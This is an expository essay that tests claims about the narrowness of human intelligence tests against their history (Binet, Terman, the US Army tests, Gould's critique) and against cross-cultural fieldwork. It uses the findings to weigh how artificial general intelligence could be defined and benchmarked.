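# Human intelligence tests, what societies value, and how to measure artificial general intelligence

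## What intelligence tests measure, and the claim that they are narrow

An intelligence test is a set of standard tasks, such as defining words or completing patterns. Examiners interpret the total score as a person's mental ability relative to other people. Schools, clinics, armies and employers have used such tests for over a century, and psychologists have argued for nearly as long about what the score measures. The argument now matters to engineers too, because several companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) describe their goal as artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI with abilities as broad as a human's. If nobody has ever measured general intelligence in people, it is unclear what a machine would have to match.

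In *Is it AGI versus Narrow Human Intelligence?*, an opinion article in Irish Tech News, David Stephen argues that all "intelligence tests for humans are niche measures" and that most of them test things people have been trained in. He says societies call people intelligent for skills with productive value, though a person may be intelligent in ways their own country or century has no use for. Employers, he adds, hire people who meet a list of requirements rather than looking for total intelligence. Stephen concludes that observers should track whether AI, even with its flaws, can now "take the place of an intelligent person" in several economic roles in a given country. He suspects that it already can in digital work. In a companion piece, *How should we rank GPT-5 on AI and Superintelligence?*, he asks why it should matter that a human can do something intelligent that AI cannot, if it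 has no economic value.

Stephen cites no research on human testing, but others hold versions of the same view with more support behind them. It runs together four claims, which could be true or false separately:

- Breadth claim: no test samples all the ways in which people are intelligent.
- Training claim: test scores depend on earlier training in what the test covers.
- Value claim: tests cover the skills that the testing society rewards, above all economically.
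- Variation claim: what counts as intelligence differs between societies and periods.

A test could cover only well-paid skills and yet depend very little on training. Societies could disagree about what to call intelligence even if the same people ranked highest under every definition. Stephen's recommendation also doesn't follow from the four claims alone. Someone who accepts them all might object that a labour market is also a selective sample, since it reflects what one country pays for in one year. Stephen embraces that dependence on place and time, but it won't satisfy someone who wants the "general" in AGI to mean something more.

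### A weak form and a strong form

The claim that intelligence tests are narrow can mean that they sample only some abilities. A stronger version is that no general ability exists, so an overall score is just a total of separate skills. Stephen's remark that humans "have never been rated for general intelligence" fits both versions, since it could mean either that nobody has built a broad enough test or that there is no general intelligence to rate.

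People who disagree about much else support the weak form of the claim. In 1994 Richard Herrnstein and Charles Murray's book *The Bell Curve* set off a public fight over intelligence scores in the United States, and the American Psychological Association appointed an eleven-member task force to review what researchers knew. Its 1996 report, by Neisser, Boodoo and colleagues, in *Intelligence*, lists creativity, wisdom, practical sense and social sensitivity as forms of intelligence that standardized tests do not sample. Gottfredson's *Mainstream Science on Intelligence*, a statement defending the tests that 52 researchers signed in 1994, describes intelligence as a very general capability to reason, plan, solve problems and learn quickly. It says that tests measure this capability well, but also that they do not measure creativity, character or personality.

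In both documents, creativity is something the tests do not measure. The task force counts it as a form of intelligence and Gottfredson does not, so part of the disagreement over whether the tests are narrow is about what the word "intelligence" covers. Gottfredson's statement is titled "Mainstream Science on Intelligence," but 48 of the 100 researchers who answered her invitation in time declined to sign it. Only seven of those 48 gave as their reason that the text did not represent the mainstream.

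Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), who include the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, state the strong form of the claim in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*: "Human intelligence is not general in any meaningful way." They argue that evolution fitted people to the tasks that mattered for survival, and that people overlook other tasks because they cannot perceive their own blind spots. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, who is widely regarded as the best human chess player in history but can be beaten by an easily written program.

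Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, object that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They argue that a brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have finite time, memory and attention, and so can handle only a small fraction of all possible problems. According to Erika Johnson's account for the University of California, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues argue in a 2026 commentary in *Nature* that general intelligence does not have to be universal. Humans cannot control eight arms independently, as an octopus can, but they are not considered narrow for that reason.

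This dispute differs from the one among psychologists, although the slogans sound alike. Goldfeder and colleagues compare the tasks humans can do with all possible tasks. Psychologists compare people with one another and ask whether the differences run along one common dimension. Evidence on one question doesn't settle the other. Some people could be better than others at nearly everything humans do, even if every human were hopeless at chess by a computer's standard. It could also be that humans can learn an enormous range of things, but no common dimension separates quick learners from slow ones.

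### From answers to an IQ

A test begins with items, meaning single questions or puzzles that an examiner presents in a fixed way. The examiner marks the answers and adds up the marks, which gives a raw score. A raw score of 42 means little by itself, because it depends on how many items there were and how hard the test's makers made them. The publisher therefore gives the same items beforehand to a norm group, a sample of people whose results fix what counts as average. An IQ expresses a person's distance from that average, on a scale that gives the norm group a mean of 100 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 15:

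IQ = 100 + 15 × (raw score − norm mean) ÷ norm standard deviation

Suppose the norm group averaged 36 marks with a standard deviation of 4. A person who scores 42 is 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, which gives an IQ of 100 + 1.5 × 15 = 122.5. Years later the publisher tests a new norm group, which averages 38 with the same standard deviation. A score of 42 is now one standard deviation above the mean, so the same answers give an IQ of 115, which is 7.5 points lower.

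An IQ is thus a position among particular people at a particular time, and it does not work like a height in centimetres. Neisser and colleagues make the point with children: one whose IQ stays the same from age six to eighteen has learned a great deal in between, and only the child's standing among others of the same age has stayed put. (The letters stand for "intelligence quotient", from an older method in which testers divided a child's "mental age" by the child's actual age. They have since dropped it.)

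The WAIS-5 is the current adult test in the Wechsler scales, the most widely used family of intelligence tests. *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?* (Winter, Trudel and Kaufman, 2024) reports that the publisher tested 2,020 Americans aged 16 to 90 between February 2023 and January 2024, and matched the sample to census figures on age, sex, ethnicity, education and region. The overall IQ combines seven subtests, in which people define words, explain how two things are alike, copy patterns with blocks, complete matrices of figures, balance pictured scales, put digits in order and copy symbols against the clock. When 201 people took the test twice, about a month apart, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.93, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. The test is therefore reliable, even if the abilities it measures are narrow.

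Norms also become outdated in practice. The customary correction of 0.3 points a year implies that the previous edition, with norms from 2007 and 2008, gave IQs about 5 points too high by the time its successor came out. But when 186 people took both editions, Winter and colleagues found a drift of only 1.2 points a decade, or about 2 points over that gap. The difference can matter because American courts use IQ in deciding whether a defendant has an intellectual disability that rules out execution.

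### What the scores have in common

People who do well on one mental test tend to do better than average on others, even when the tasks look unrelated. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold, and the single dimension that best summarises it the general factor, or g. g can be calculated from test scores, but interpretations of it differ. Those collected by Neisser and colleagues range from a mere statistical regularity to a kind of mental energy. *Carroll's Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years* (McGrew, 2023) separates "psychometric g", the calculated factor, from "theoretical g", the still unidentified brain mechanism that is supposed to produce it. Defenders of the strong form of the claim that intelligence tests are narrow can accept psychometric g but not theoretical g.

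Psychologists usually organize cognitive abilities using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) model, which has g at the top, broad abilities in the middle and narrow ones at the bottom. The two broad abilities that matter most here are fluid reasoning, which is solving unfamiliar problems, and crystallized knowledge, which is using what one has learned. The number of abilities varies with the version of the model. *General Ability Level Moderates Cognitive–Achievement Relations for Mathematics* (2025) gives about eight broad abilities and more than 80 narrow ones, while *Cognitive–Mathematics Relations* (2026) gives 17 broad ones.

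The joint name Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) suggests that Horn and Carroll agreed more than they did. Richard Woodcock, a test author, brokered the name in 1999 for practical reasons, and McGrew, who worked with both men, recalls that it came to annoy them. Carroll thought g might reflect something biological, although he admitted that it might be a mathematical artifact. Horn thought it was only a statistical abstraction. A publisher can therefore build a test on CHC theory without settling whether a general ability exists.

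The definitions bear on the four claims. *Cognitive–Mathematics Relations* describes crystallized knowledge (under its newer name, comprehension-knowledge) as covering what is "culturally significant". On that definition, this part of a test is meant to depend on the surrounding society, so critics who point this out are repeating the designers' own description. Fluid reasoning is supposed to work without previously learned information or habits, so the training claim would be a much more serious objection if it also held there.

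### AGI and benchmarks

A benchmark is the machine counterpart of a test. It is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) breaks a benchmark into a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon. In one well-known benchmark, the task is answering grade-school mathematics word problems, the metric is an exact match with the right answer, and the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning. A benchmark usually has no norm group, so a model's score is a plain percentage that doesn't compare it with a population. About a third of the 445 benchmarks reviewed in the paper came with a human baseline.

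People disagree about what "AGI" means, and until they agree, no benchmark can settle whether a system qualifies. In Goldfeder and colleagues' survey, one definition requires the versatility of a well-educated adult, another requires the ability to do nearly any cognitive task a human can, and OpenAI's requires outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. Some definitions are based on what a system can already do, and others on what it can learn to do. The disagreement is wide enough that, according to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Chen and his colleagues think generally intelligent systems already exist, while Goldfeder's group would drop the term AGI altogether.

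### When a score means what it seems to mean

Construct validity is how far a test measures the quality it is said to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for things that nobody can observe directly, such as personality, but it also applies to benchmarks. Bean and colleagues describe a benchmark that borrows questions from a mathematics exam where calculators are forbidden. The examiners chose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a good score does not show how well a model handles larger numbers. Nearly half of the definitions in their review concerned phenomena whose meaning is contested, and only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity.

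The second condition, measurement invariance, concerns comparisons between groups. It holds when people of equal ability have the same expected score whatever group they belong to. Wicherts and Dolan (2010), in *Measurement invariance in confirmatory factor analysis*, write it as E(Y | η, group) = E(Y | η), where Y is the test score, η the ability and E the expected value. The condition allows groups to differ in average ability.

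Wicherts and Dolan give an example from a Dutch intelligence test for children. In one memory subtest, children learn names, several of which come from Dutch fairy tales. A child who grew up with the tales has an advantage over a child with an equally good memory who did not, so an item with such a name breaks invariance. Wicherts and Dolan compared 196 seven-year-olds from the Dutch majority with 131 of Moroccan and Turkish descent. The names subtest and another memory subtest were about equally good indicators of memory, so a real difference in memory should have produced similar gaps on both, but the gap was far larger on the names. The gaps in vocabulary and storytelling were also larger than a real difference in ability would explain. Together, the three subtests lowered the minority children's IQ scores by about 7 points, in a test that an earlier analysis had judged to have little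 bias.

The same question arises when comparing generations. Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues ask in *Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?* whether rising scores reflect a rise in the underlying abilities, which would follow only if the tests were invariant across the years. The question also arises, in an extreme form, when comparing people with a computer program.

### Which evidence bears on which claim

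The best evidence on whether the tests are narrow is how strongly scores correlate with performance outside the test. A list of what the tests leave out is not enough, because the omissions matter little if people who do well on the tested tasks also do well on the omitted ones. The claim about training can be tested with experiments that train some people and not others, and with comparisons of children with more and less schooling. The most important result is whether gains transfer to unfamiliar problems. Gains limited to the practised items suggest that people have learned the test, while wider gains may mean that training improved the ability itself.

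Historical documents can help assess the value claim because they can show what the test makers kept, what they discarded and whom they worked for. Prediction studies are also relevant, but both sides cite them. Curry (2026), in *IQ tests are back and as dangerous as ever*, argues that the tests capture one variety of intelligence, which their makers targeted because it predicts success in white-collar jobs. Gottfredson takes the link with success as a sign that reasoning helps in almost everything people do. Prediction results from settings that the testing society does not reward would better distinguish the two interpretations. Assessing the variation claim requires fieldwork on what people elsewhere mean by intelligence. It also requires checks of measurement invariance, because a different word for cleverness does not prove a different ability.

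The strong form depends mostly on correlations and where they come from. Curry points out that test makers discarded questions that did not correlate positively with the others, so some of the agreement among the surviving items is a product of selection. Scott Barry Kaufman, in Scientific American's *IQ and Society*, suggests another source: societies made these particular skills the foundation of schooling, so children develop them together. A positive manifold would be much harder to explain in either way if it appeared among tasks that nobody had picked for their correlations, in people with little or no common schooling.

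## How the tests were built: evidence from historical documents

Francis Galton made the first attempt to measure intelligence, in late nineteenth-century Britain, by testing people's senses. According to Minton's (1998) *Introduction to New Methods for the Diagnosis of the Intellectual Level*, Galton assumed that people who could tell fine sensations apart were highly intelligent. Alfred Binet, the French psychologist whose scale led to the modern tests, thought the senses mattered very little. He pointed to Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind but obviously very intelligent. The two men disagreed about what to look for before they had any scores, and the test makers' own papers are the best record of such choices.

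### A scale for Paris schools

*DeSanctis vs Binet tests* (2022) places the first well-developed intelligence tests in a period when European states were making primary school free and compulsory for children of every ability. Binet in France and Sante De Sanctis in Italy both presented their tests in 1905. In October 1904, the French minister of public instruction had appointed a commission on the schooling of "defective" children. The commission ruled that no school could move a child to a special class without an examination showing that the child could not benefit normally from ordinary lessons. Binet and Simon (1916), in *The Development of Intelligence in Children*, an English edition of their papers, point out that the commission never said how to carry out the examination.

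Binet and his colleague Théodore Simon, a physician, set out to supply a method. They had good reason to distrust existing diagnoses. One child had arrived at an asylum with four medical certificates giving diagnoses of "imbecile", "idiot", "feeble-minded" and "degenerate". The first three were clinical grades at the time, and doctors assigned them largely by impression. Binet and Simon also wanted to spare children who did not belong in a special class from being placed in one, since a place there would never be a mark of distinction.

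*New Methods for the Diagnosis of the Intellectual Level of Subnormals* (Binet, 1905) describes each of the thirty tasks in the 1905 scale, which are arranged in rising order of difficulty. In the first, the examiner moves a lighted match and watches whether the child's eyes follow it. Later the child has to tell a piece of chocolate from a block of wood, repeat three digits, and say how a fly differs from a butterfly. Near the end the child makes a sentence out of "Paris", "river" and "fortune", and works out what time it would be if the two hands of a clock changed places. Some tasks contain traps. For example, while the child is pointing out things in a picture, the examiner asks in the same tone for the "patapoum", which doesn't exist.

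Binet included the traps because he thought the core of intelligence was judgment, or good sense, and that memory was separate. He and Simon were observing a girl whose memory was far better than their own, yet they classed her as an imbecile. So they cared less about how many mistakes a child made than about whether the mistakes were absurd.

Binet also wanted to keep schooling from affecting the result. The examiner was to treat the child as a "complete ignoramus" who could neither read nor write, and no task was supposed to reward rote learning. But the tasks still assumed some experience of the world. Binet had met Paris schoolchildren who had never seen a butterfly, and even ten-year-olds who had never seen the Seine. So before asking how two objects differed, the examiner had to check that the child knew both. This was sensible, but it only works for experience that an examiner can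 ask about quickly.

Binet's first scale barely tested the ability to learn quickly, which is part of Gottfredson's definition of intelligence. Binet had often given people five minutes alone to learn a passage of prose or verse, and he thought the results instructive. He left the exercise out of the scale because an examination longer than twenty minutes would tire the child.

### A ranking that looks like a length

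Binet held that his scale ranked different intelligences but did not measure intelligence in the strict sense. Intellectual qualities, he wrote, "cannot be measured as linear surfaces are measured". There is no way to lay one person's judgment against another's and see how much greater it is, as anyone can with the lengths of two sticks. For practical purposes, he considered a ranking as good as a measure.

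In 1908 Binet and Simon sorted the tasks by the age at which ordinary children passed them, which made the results look more like a measurement. In the final version of 1911, most ages have five tasks, and each task a child passes above their base level adds a fifth of a year. A child who passes everything at the six-year level and eight of the later tasks has a mental level of 6 + 8/5 = 7.6 years. Binet warned that the fraction was unreliable because it changed from one examination to the next. He had already called the 1908 scoring rule arbitrary, and he thought a different rule would have given quite different results. He also thought the scale was unlike the weighing machine in a railway station, which prints a ticket for whoever steps on it.

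The norms were also based on few children. According to the translator's preface to *A Method of Measuring The Development of the Intelligence of Young Children* (Binet and Simon, 1913), there were ten at each of the younger ages and fifteen at each of the older ones, all average pupils. Binet and Simon's favourite task in the manual, the one they would have kept if they could keep only one, was to show a child a picture and ask what was in it. A three-year-old lists things ("a man, a bed"), a seven-year-old describes what is going on, and a twelve-year-old interprets it, seeing that the man at the window is a prisoner. The task requires no schooling in the narrow sense, but it does require a good deal of language.

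Experience led Binet and his collaborators to remove tasks as well as add them. The 1911 revision dropped reading, dictation and copying a written sentence because these were too close to schoolwork. It also dropped giving one's age, counting one's fingers and reciting the days of the week, because children pick these up from parents or friends. The main requirement for a task was that more children passed it at older ages. Beyond that, Binet thought it hardly mattered which tasks an examiner used, as long as there were many. One of his collaborators had tried an Italian set of about forty questions, and the total number of right answers rose steadily with age even though most of the questions were badly suited to children.

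Binet deliberately mixed his tasks so that the peculiarities of each would matter less in the total score, which makes it harder to describe his test as a sample of a few trained skills. In England, Charles Spearman had already argued in 1904 that performances on different tasks share a common factor. Binet arrived at a total score by a more practical method that did not depend on Spearman's explanation.

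### The well-off children of Brussels

Results from the scale soon raised the problem of social class. Two Belgian educators, Ovide Decroly and Julia Degand, gave it to 43 pupils at their private school in Brussels. On average, the children scored a year and a half ahead of the Paris norms, and only one scored behind them, by a few months. Some critics concluded that the tasks were too easy or depended too much on instruction.

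Binet asked for the records and details about the families. The parents were well-known physicians, professors and lawyers, and the classes had eight to ten pupils, whereas his Paris norms came from large classes in poor districts. He found that the children's lead was greatest on tasks that depended on language, such as describing pictures and defining abstract words, and on things he thought children learned at home, such as the names of colours and months. It was smaller on school exercises like dictation. He decided not to change the scale, because he thought the children really were more advanced. He didn't claim to know why, and wrote that heredity and education would be hard to separate when both were at work.

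He did look for confirmation. A Paris headmaster tested thirty children from a poor school and thirty of the same ages from a better-off one, and found the better-off children ahead by about three-quarters of a year. Sixteen of them were ahead of their age, against five in the poor school. But the same headmaster had found no link between family circumstances and mental level among fifty pupils at his own school.

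Binet himself gives the training claim some support. He attributed several tasks to "home training" and removed the days of the week for much the same reason, but the 1911 scale still included naming four colours and naming the months. His rule for keeping learned facts out was sound, but he applied it unevenly. The wealthy children's lead shows that a mental level of nine years meant nine years by the standard of poor Parisian schoolchildren. It doesn't show that the scale measured only upbringing, since upbringing may also improve judgment.

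### Terman's revisions

Henry Goddard, who ran a laboratory at an institution for "feeble-minded" children in Vineland, New Jersey, thought the age scale was far too simple when he first read about it. He changed his mind when its results agreed with what the staff already believed about the children. By 1916 his laboratory had sent out 22,000 copies of a pamphlet on the tests and 88,000 record forms.

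In the same year Lewis Terman of Stanford University published what became the standard American version. He enlarged the scale to 90 tasks, tried it on about 1,000 Californian schoolchildren and reported the result as an IQ in the older sense, which is mental level divided by age, times 100. If the child with a mental level of 7.6 is eight years old, the IQ is 100 × 7.6 ÷ 8 = 95. Terman kept Binet's requirement that more children should pass a task at higher ages. He also grouped children of the same age by their IQ on the whole scale and required the high group to pass each task clearly more often than the low group. Curry's charge that test makers discarded questions that did not agree with the rest is therefore fair for this scale. But this rule could only select from the tasks that had been tried. If the abilities behind them had been completely unrelated, few tasks would have met it,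 so the number Terman rejected matters a great deal.

Terman's purposes fit the value claim better than Binet's do. He hoped that identifying people of low ability would reduce crime, poverty and industrial inefficiency, partly by preventing them from having children. He stated these economic and eugenic aims openly. But the tests used tasks that nobody does for a living, such as repeating digits backwards or working out the shape of a hole in a folded sheet of paper. These tasks were only a means to the result that Terman's society valued, which he expected the scores to predict.

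Terman and Maud Merrill's 1937 revision shows how a value judgment can enter a test through the choice of items. Boys did better on some trial tasks and girls on others. Terman and Merrill dropped the tasks with the largest differences because they thought these differences probably reflected unequal experience and would be unfair. The near-equality of the sexes on the finished scale is therefore partly a result of design, though Terman had already found only a small difference, slightly in the girls' favour at most ages, on the 1916 scale. The test makers did not make the same adjustment for social class. They might have argued that class differences in scores reflected real differences in ability, but that judgment would have needed evidence beyond the scores themselves.

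### Testing an army

Binet and Simon had already suggested to the French war ministry that it test recruits. After the United States entered the First World War in 1917, Robert Yerkes, the president of the American Psychological Association, brought together a group that included Terman and Goddard, and army examiners then tested more than 1.7 million men. New Learning Online's *Yerkes' Army Intelligence Tests*, in a passage from the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould, describes three kinds of examination. Men who could read took the written Army Alpha. Those who could not, or who failed Alpha, took a picture test called Army Beta, and anyone who failed Beta was supposed to have an individual examination.

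The *Army Alpha* page from ASVAB, the US military's present-day entrance test, reproduces some of the questions. Examinees had to choose which of "kitten", "head", "knife" and "penny" goes with "hat" as "foot" goes with "shoe", continue the series 18, 14, 17, 13, 16, 12 (the answer is 15, 11), and say whether denim is a dance, a food, a fabric or a drink. The number series requires little more than familiarity with numbers, but the denim question requires a fact that only some men would have come across, however well they could reason.

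The Army Beta test avoided words. *Stephen Jay Gould's Analysis of the Army Beta Test* (Warne, Burton and colleagues, 2019) describes its seven parts, in which men traced mazes, counted the cubes in a drawing, continued patterns of Xs and Os, replaced digits with symbols, compared long numbers, drew the missing part of a picture and showed how pieces would fit together into a square. Between April 1918 and January 1919, 483,469 men took the test, and for most of them the consequences were slight. The army discharged 0.5% of all the men it tested and sent a little over 1% to labour units or special training battalions, and no man lost his place because of a score alone.

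Men with more schooling tended to score higher. Within groups of similar background, the median correlation between score and years of education was 0.65 for Alpha and 0.55 for Beta. The army psychologists took this as a sign that intelligent people stay in school longer. It could equally mean that school raises scores, which later research has shown to be true to some degree. Immigrants who had lived longer in the United States also scored higher, and Yerkes' report left open whether they had learned something there or whether the more successful ones had stayed. Correlations from data collected only once, from grown men, cannot separate these explanations.

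### Gould's criticism of Beta and the reply

Gould made Beta notorious in *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981). He said that its pictures were culturally biased, that frightened and confused men could not follow the instructions, that the time limits were absurdly short, and that it was "ludicrous" to think the test measured intelligence. As part of his evidence, he gave the test to 53 Harvard students, most of whom could not finish three of the parts in time.

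The historical record contradicts Gould on several points. He quoted a complaint that men at the back of a crowded room in Camp Hancock, Georgia, could not hear, and he attributed it to the chief tester. Warne and colleagues traced it to one of fourteen commanding officers there, and the other thirteen had reported favourably. The psychologists had tried out the instructions repeatedly, and examiners could give help in Italian, Russian and other languages. Only 4% of the men scored below 10 points out of 118, so most had understood at least part of what to do. Among men with four years of schooling, white immigrants did slightly better than white men born in the United States, which is hard to explain if language was the main obstacle. The time limits had been longer in trials, but the psychologists shortened them to make Beta scores comparable with Alpha scores and because literate men found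 the test too easy.

The defence of the pictures is less convincing. Gould objected to items such as a phonograph without its horn and a tennis court without its net. Warne and colleagues answer that many illiterate men came from the countryside and would at least have noticed a pig without a tail. That is probably true, but a farm labourer might still not have noticed the missing tennis net. In the Dutch children's test, fairy-tale names distorted a memory score, which shows that a few culturally loaded items can disadvantage one group even when the test works well overall. To find out whether this happened with Beta, one would have to compare the groups' results on each item.

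Warne and colleagues dispute Gould's largest claim, that Beta did not measure intelligence at all, by citing the army's own figures. Beta scores correlated at 0.81 with Alpha and at 0.73 with Terman's scale, and they also correlated with officers' ratings of soldiers' job performance. Warne and colleagues then gave Beta to 205 students at an American university with open admission. They had registered their analyses beforehand because they knew that they disliked Gould's book. The students' total scores correlated at 0.38 with their self-reported scores on a college admissions test, and at only 0.14 with their grades. The reliability of the total score was low, at 0.49. A statistical model with one common factor fitted the results about as well as a model with a separate factor for the parts that used written numbers.

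The comparison of models counts against Gould's suggestion that unfamiliar digits spoiled the test for men who could not read. It is much weaker evidence about what the common factor is. Men with more schooling might do better on every part because they reason better or because they are used to pencils, diagrams and time limits, and either would produce a single factor. Beta's agreement with Alpha and with Terman's scale doesn't settle this either, because many of the same people had designed all three. Officers' ratings are stronger evidence because they come from outside the tests, although they still concern performance that the army valued. Gould was wrong to treat Beta as meaningless, but the reply does not establish that Beta measured one general ability.

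### Lippmann, Terman and Boring

Army testing gave the young profession of psychology new credibility, as the teaching site History Matters explains, and it also started a public argument about democracy. The psychologists had reported that the average white draftee had a mental age of about 13, and popular writers concluded that the country was full of adults with children's minds. In *The Mental Age of Americans*, the first of six articles in The New Republic, Lippmann (1922) objected that the average adult cannot be less intelligent than the average adult, and that saying so was like saying that "the average mile was three quarters of a mile long". An earlier sample had put adult mental age at about 16. When a far larger sample gave a lower number, the obvious conclusion was that the earlier standard had been wrong.

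Some of the journalist Walter Lippmann's criticisms resemble Binet's own warnings. In *The Mystery of the "A" Men* (1922), he argues that an intelligence test is not a measure like a ruler, because people have learned to isolate length, whether in soldiers or in a heap of bricks, but nobody has isolated intelligence that way. In *The Reliability of Intelligence Tests* (1922), he imagines a committee of sports experts devising a one-hour test of every man's athletic capacity for his whole career. This is an early form of the breadth claim. It is a good objection to grand claims for a short test, but it isn't decisive without an experiment, because a few exercises might predict performance in many sports quite well.

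Lippmann conceded in *The Abuse of the Tests* (1922) that tests might be a considerable help in sorting children into school classes, which was roughly what Binet had wanted them for. He mainly objected to the claim that the tests measured something inborn. In *The Future for the Tests* (1922), he asked how psychologists could be so sure about heredity when their observations began at the age of four.

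Terman replied sarcastically in *The Great Conspiracy*, portraying Lippmann as a knight riding out against the testers just as the politician William Jennings Bryan had ridden out against the theory of evolution. Terman's serious argument was that people clearly differ in intellectual endowment and that psychologists could now measure the differences. But Lippmann could accept that children differ in ability and still doubt that a test taken at school age reveals what they were born with. Binet had been more cautious on this point than Terman, his American successor. He limited the 1905 scale to a child's present state and refused to distinguish acquired from congenital deficiency or to predict the child's future.

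Edwin Boring, a Harvard psychologist who had worked on the army report, wrote the best-known sentence from these years in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* (1923): "intelligence is what the tests test". Boring called this definition narrow and offered it as a starting point until further research could extend it, though people often quote it as an admission that the whole subject is circular. He thought that psychologists would have done better to choose a technical term, because the ordinary word "intelligence" means much more.

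Boring then went further than his definition allowed. He explained that separate tests correlate only moderately because each calls on a special ability as well as a common factor. When examiners add up many tests, the special abilities are supposed to cancel out and leave the common factor. Boring compared this factor to the power of an engine and the special abilities to the machines it drives. He supposed that some competent army surgeons who had scored low had less of this power and had taken longer to acquire their skill. His definition doesn't require a common factor, since a total score can be useful even if no single factor underlies it. Boring also read a correlation of 60% as meaning that a capacity consisted of 60% intelligence. By the usual reckoning, a correlation of 0.6 means that two measures share 0.6², or 36%, of their variance, which leaves more room for special abilities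 than he thought.

Someone who thinks the tests are narrow can therefore cite Boring, a leading psychologist of the period, but he conceded only the weak form of that claim and clearly did not accept the strong form.

### Skills that lost their standing

The variation claim concerns changes over longer periods than the history of the tests. In 1905, the year of Binet's first scale, the Qing court abolished China's civil service examinations because it wanted officials with a modern schooling. For centuries, ambitious men had spent years mastering the Confucian classics and a strict form of essay to pass them, and success brought office and prestige. The abolition fits the value claim very well, because the skill lost most of its worth when the state stopped rewarding it. It is weaker evidence that intelligence itself had changed. The examinations openly tested learning, and the men who did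 best at them might also have done best under the new system.

Mental calculation is a closer case, since people had taken it as a sign of intelligence in its own right. The historian Lorraine Daston argues in *Enlightenment Calculations* (1994) that it lost this standing as less educated people took over the work. In the 1790s the French engineer Gaspard de Prony organized the production of huge mathematical tables like a factory. A few mathematicians chose the formulas, a second group turned them into simple steps, and dozens of workers only added and subtracted. Once people with little education could produce accurate results, calculation began to look like drudgery, and later a machine could do it. Only the routine part lost prestige, while choosing the formulas was still admired. Societies therefore seem to stop treating a skill as a sign of intelligence not only when it loses economic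 value, but also when they find out how little understanding it requires.

Chess has had a similar history. Binet studied blindfold chess players and, according to New World Encyclopedia's *Alfred Binet*, concluded that they needed experience and imagination as well as memory. In 1958 the computer scientists Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon suggested that a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellect. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, few people drew that conclusion. It is reasonable to learn from the result, which showed that a program could play superb chess by searching through enormous numbers of moves and be unable to do anything else, though one could also call this moving the goalposts. Skill at chess may still be evidence of a person's other abilities, even if it is almost useless for judging a program's.

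In *The AI Effect* (2023), Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin tested whether reading about advances in AI changes which attributes people consider essential to being human. Participants rated some attributes that people thought AI could share, such as using logic and remembering things, and others that seemed distinctively human, such as having a personality and having relationships. Those who had read about advances in AI rated the distinctively human attributes as more essential than those who had not. The experiments support the suspicion that people redraw the line between humans and machines when a machine comes close to it. However, the question was about being human, and someone could decide that love matters more to humanity than logic does without changing their mind about which of the two is a form of intelligence.

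### Why a test's origin doesn't settle what it measures

Historical documents are good evidence of purposes and choices, and they largely support the value claim about why institutions paid for tests, though schools and armies mattered at least as much as wages. This doesn't mean that the tests measure nothing general, because a test that a ministry commissions for a narrow purpose may work more widely, and one that psychologists design with high ambitions may work only in the classroom. The selection of items doesn't settle the question either, because Terman's rule would have kept skills that happened to go together in Californian schools as readily as good indicators of a general ability.

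## Intelligence and testing in other societies: evidence from fieldwork

Terman chose the tasks for his scale by trying them on Californian schoolchildren, so his figures could not show how the same tasks would work among people who had never been to school. Since the 1930s, psychologists and anthropologists have tried to find out by testing people in places with few schools. Some of them began by asking what people there mean by intelligence.

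### What people call intelligence

In Uganda, Mallory Wober asked people to rate the word *obugezi*, roughly "intelligence" in the language of the Baganda, on scales between opposite adjectives. According to *Towards an Understanding of the Kiganda Concept of Intelligence* (Wober, 1974), villagers thought of it as slow and careful, while more Westernized Ugandans associated it more readily with speed. The Wechsler scales include a timed task, and Army Beta had short time limits throughout. A villager who worked slowly and carefully on each item would lose marks for behavior that other villagers considered intelligent.

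Pierre Dasen asked Baoulé adults in Ivory Coast to explain *n'glouèlê*, their word for intelligence, and reported their answers in *The Cross-Cultural Study of Intelligence* (1984). The adults put social qualities first, especially a child's readiness to help in the house and fields without being told. Sharp observation, a good memory and skilful hands also counted, but mainly when a child used them to benefit others.

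The Luo of western Kenya have four words for what English calls intelligence: *rieko* (knowledge and skill), *luoro* (respect), *winjo* (understanding how to handle real-life problems) and *paro* (initiative). In *The organisation of Luo conceptions of intelligence*, Grigorenko, Geissler and colleagues (2001) studied how villagers use these words and collected ratings of children on each quality from other children, teachers and adults in the community. The ratings fell into two groups, one social and emotional and the other cognitive. Only ratings of *rieko* correlated with school achievement and scores on conventional ability tests. The tests therefore measured part of what the Luo mean by intelligence but missed most of it.

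Americans also use the word "intelligence" more broadly than test makers do. In 1981 Robert Sternberg and colleagues asked people in places such as a railway station and a supermarket to list intelligent behaviours, and had others rate the lists. As Sternberg (2002) recounts in *Cultural Explorations of Human Intelligence Around the World*, the laypeople's idea of intelligence had three parts: practical problem solving, verbal ability and social competence. Sternberg adds that conventional tests measure only the first. They seem to measure some verbal ability too, since defining words is a standard subtest, but he is right that they leave out social competence. When he and a colleague did similar research in Taiwan, they found a cognitive factor and four others, including getting on with people and knowing when not to show off one's intellect.

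Much of the contrast is therefore between laypeople and psychologists rather than between Africa and the West. This supports the breadth claim at least as much as the variation claim. Societies seem to differ in emphasis, since respect and unprompted helpfulness matter more in the Baoulé and Luo accounts than in the American one. But ideas of intelligence also differ within a single American city. Sternberg reports that in a study of 359 parents from several ethnic groups in San Jose, California, children did better at school when their parents' idea of intelligence was closer to their teachers'. That fits the value claim, although families who share a teacher's outlook may also help their children in other ways.

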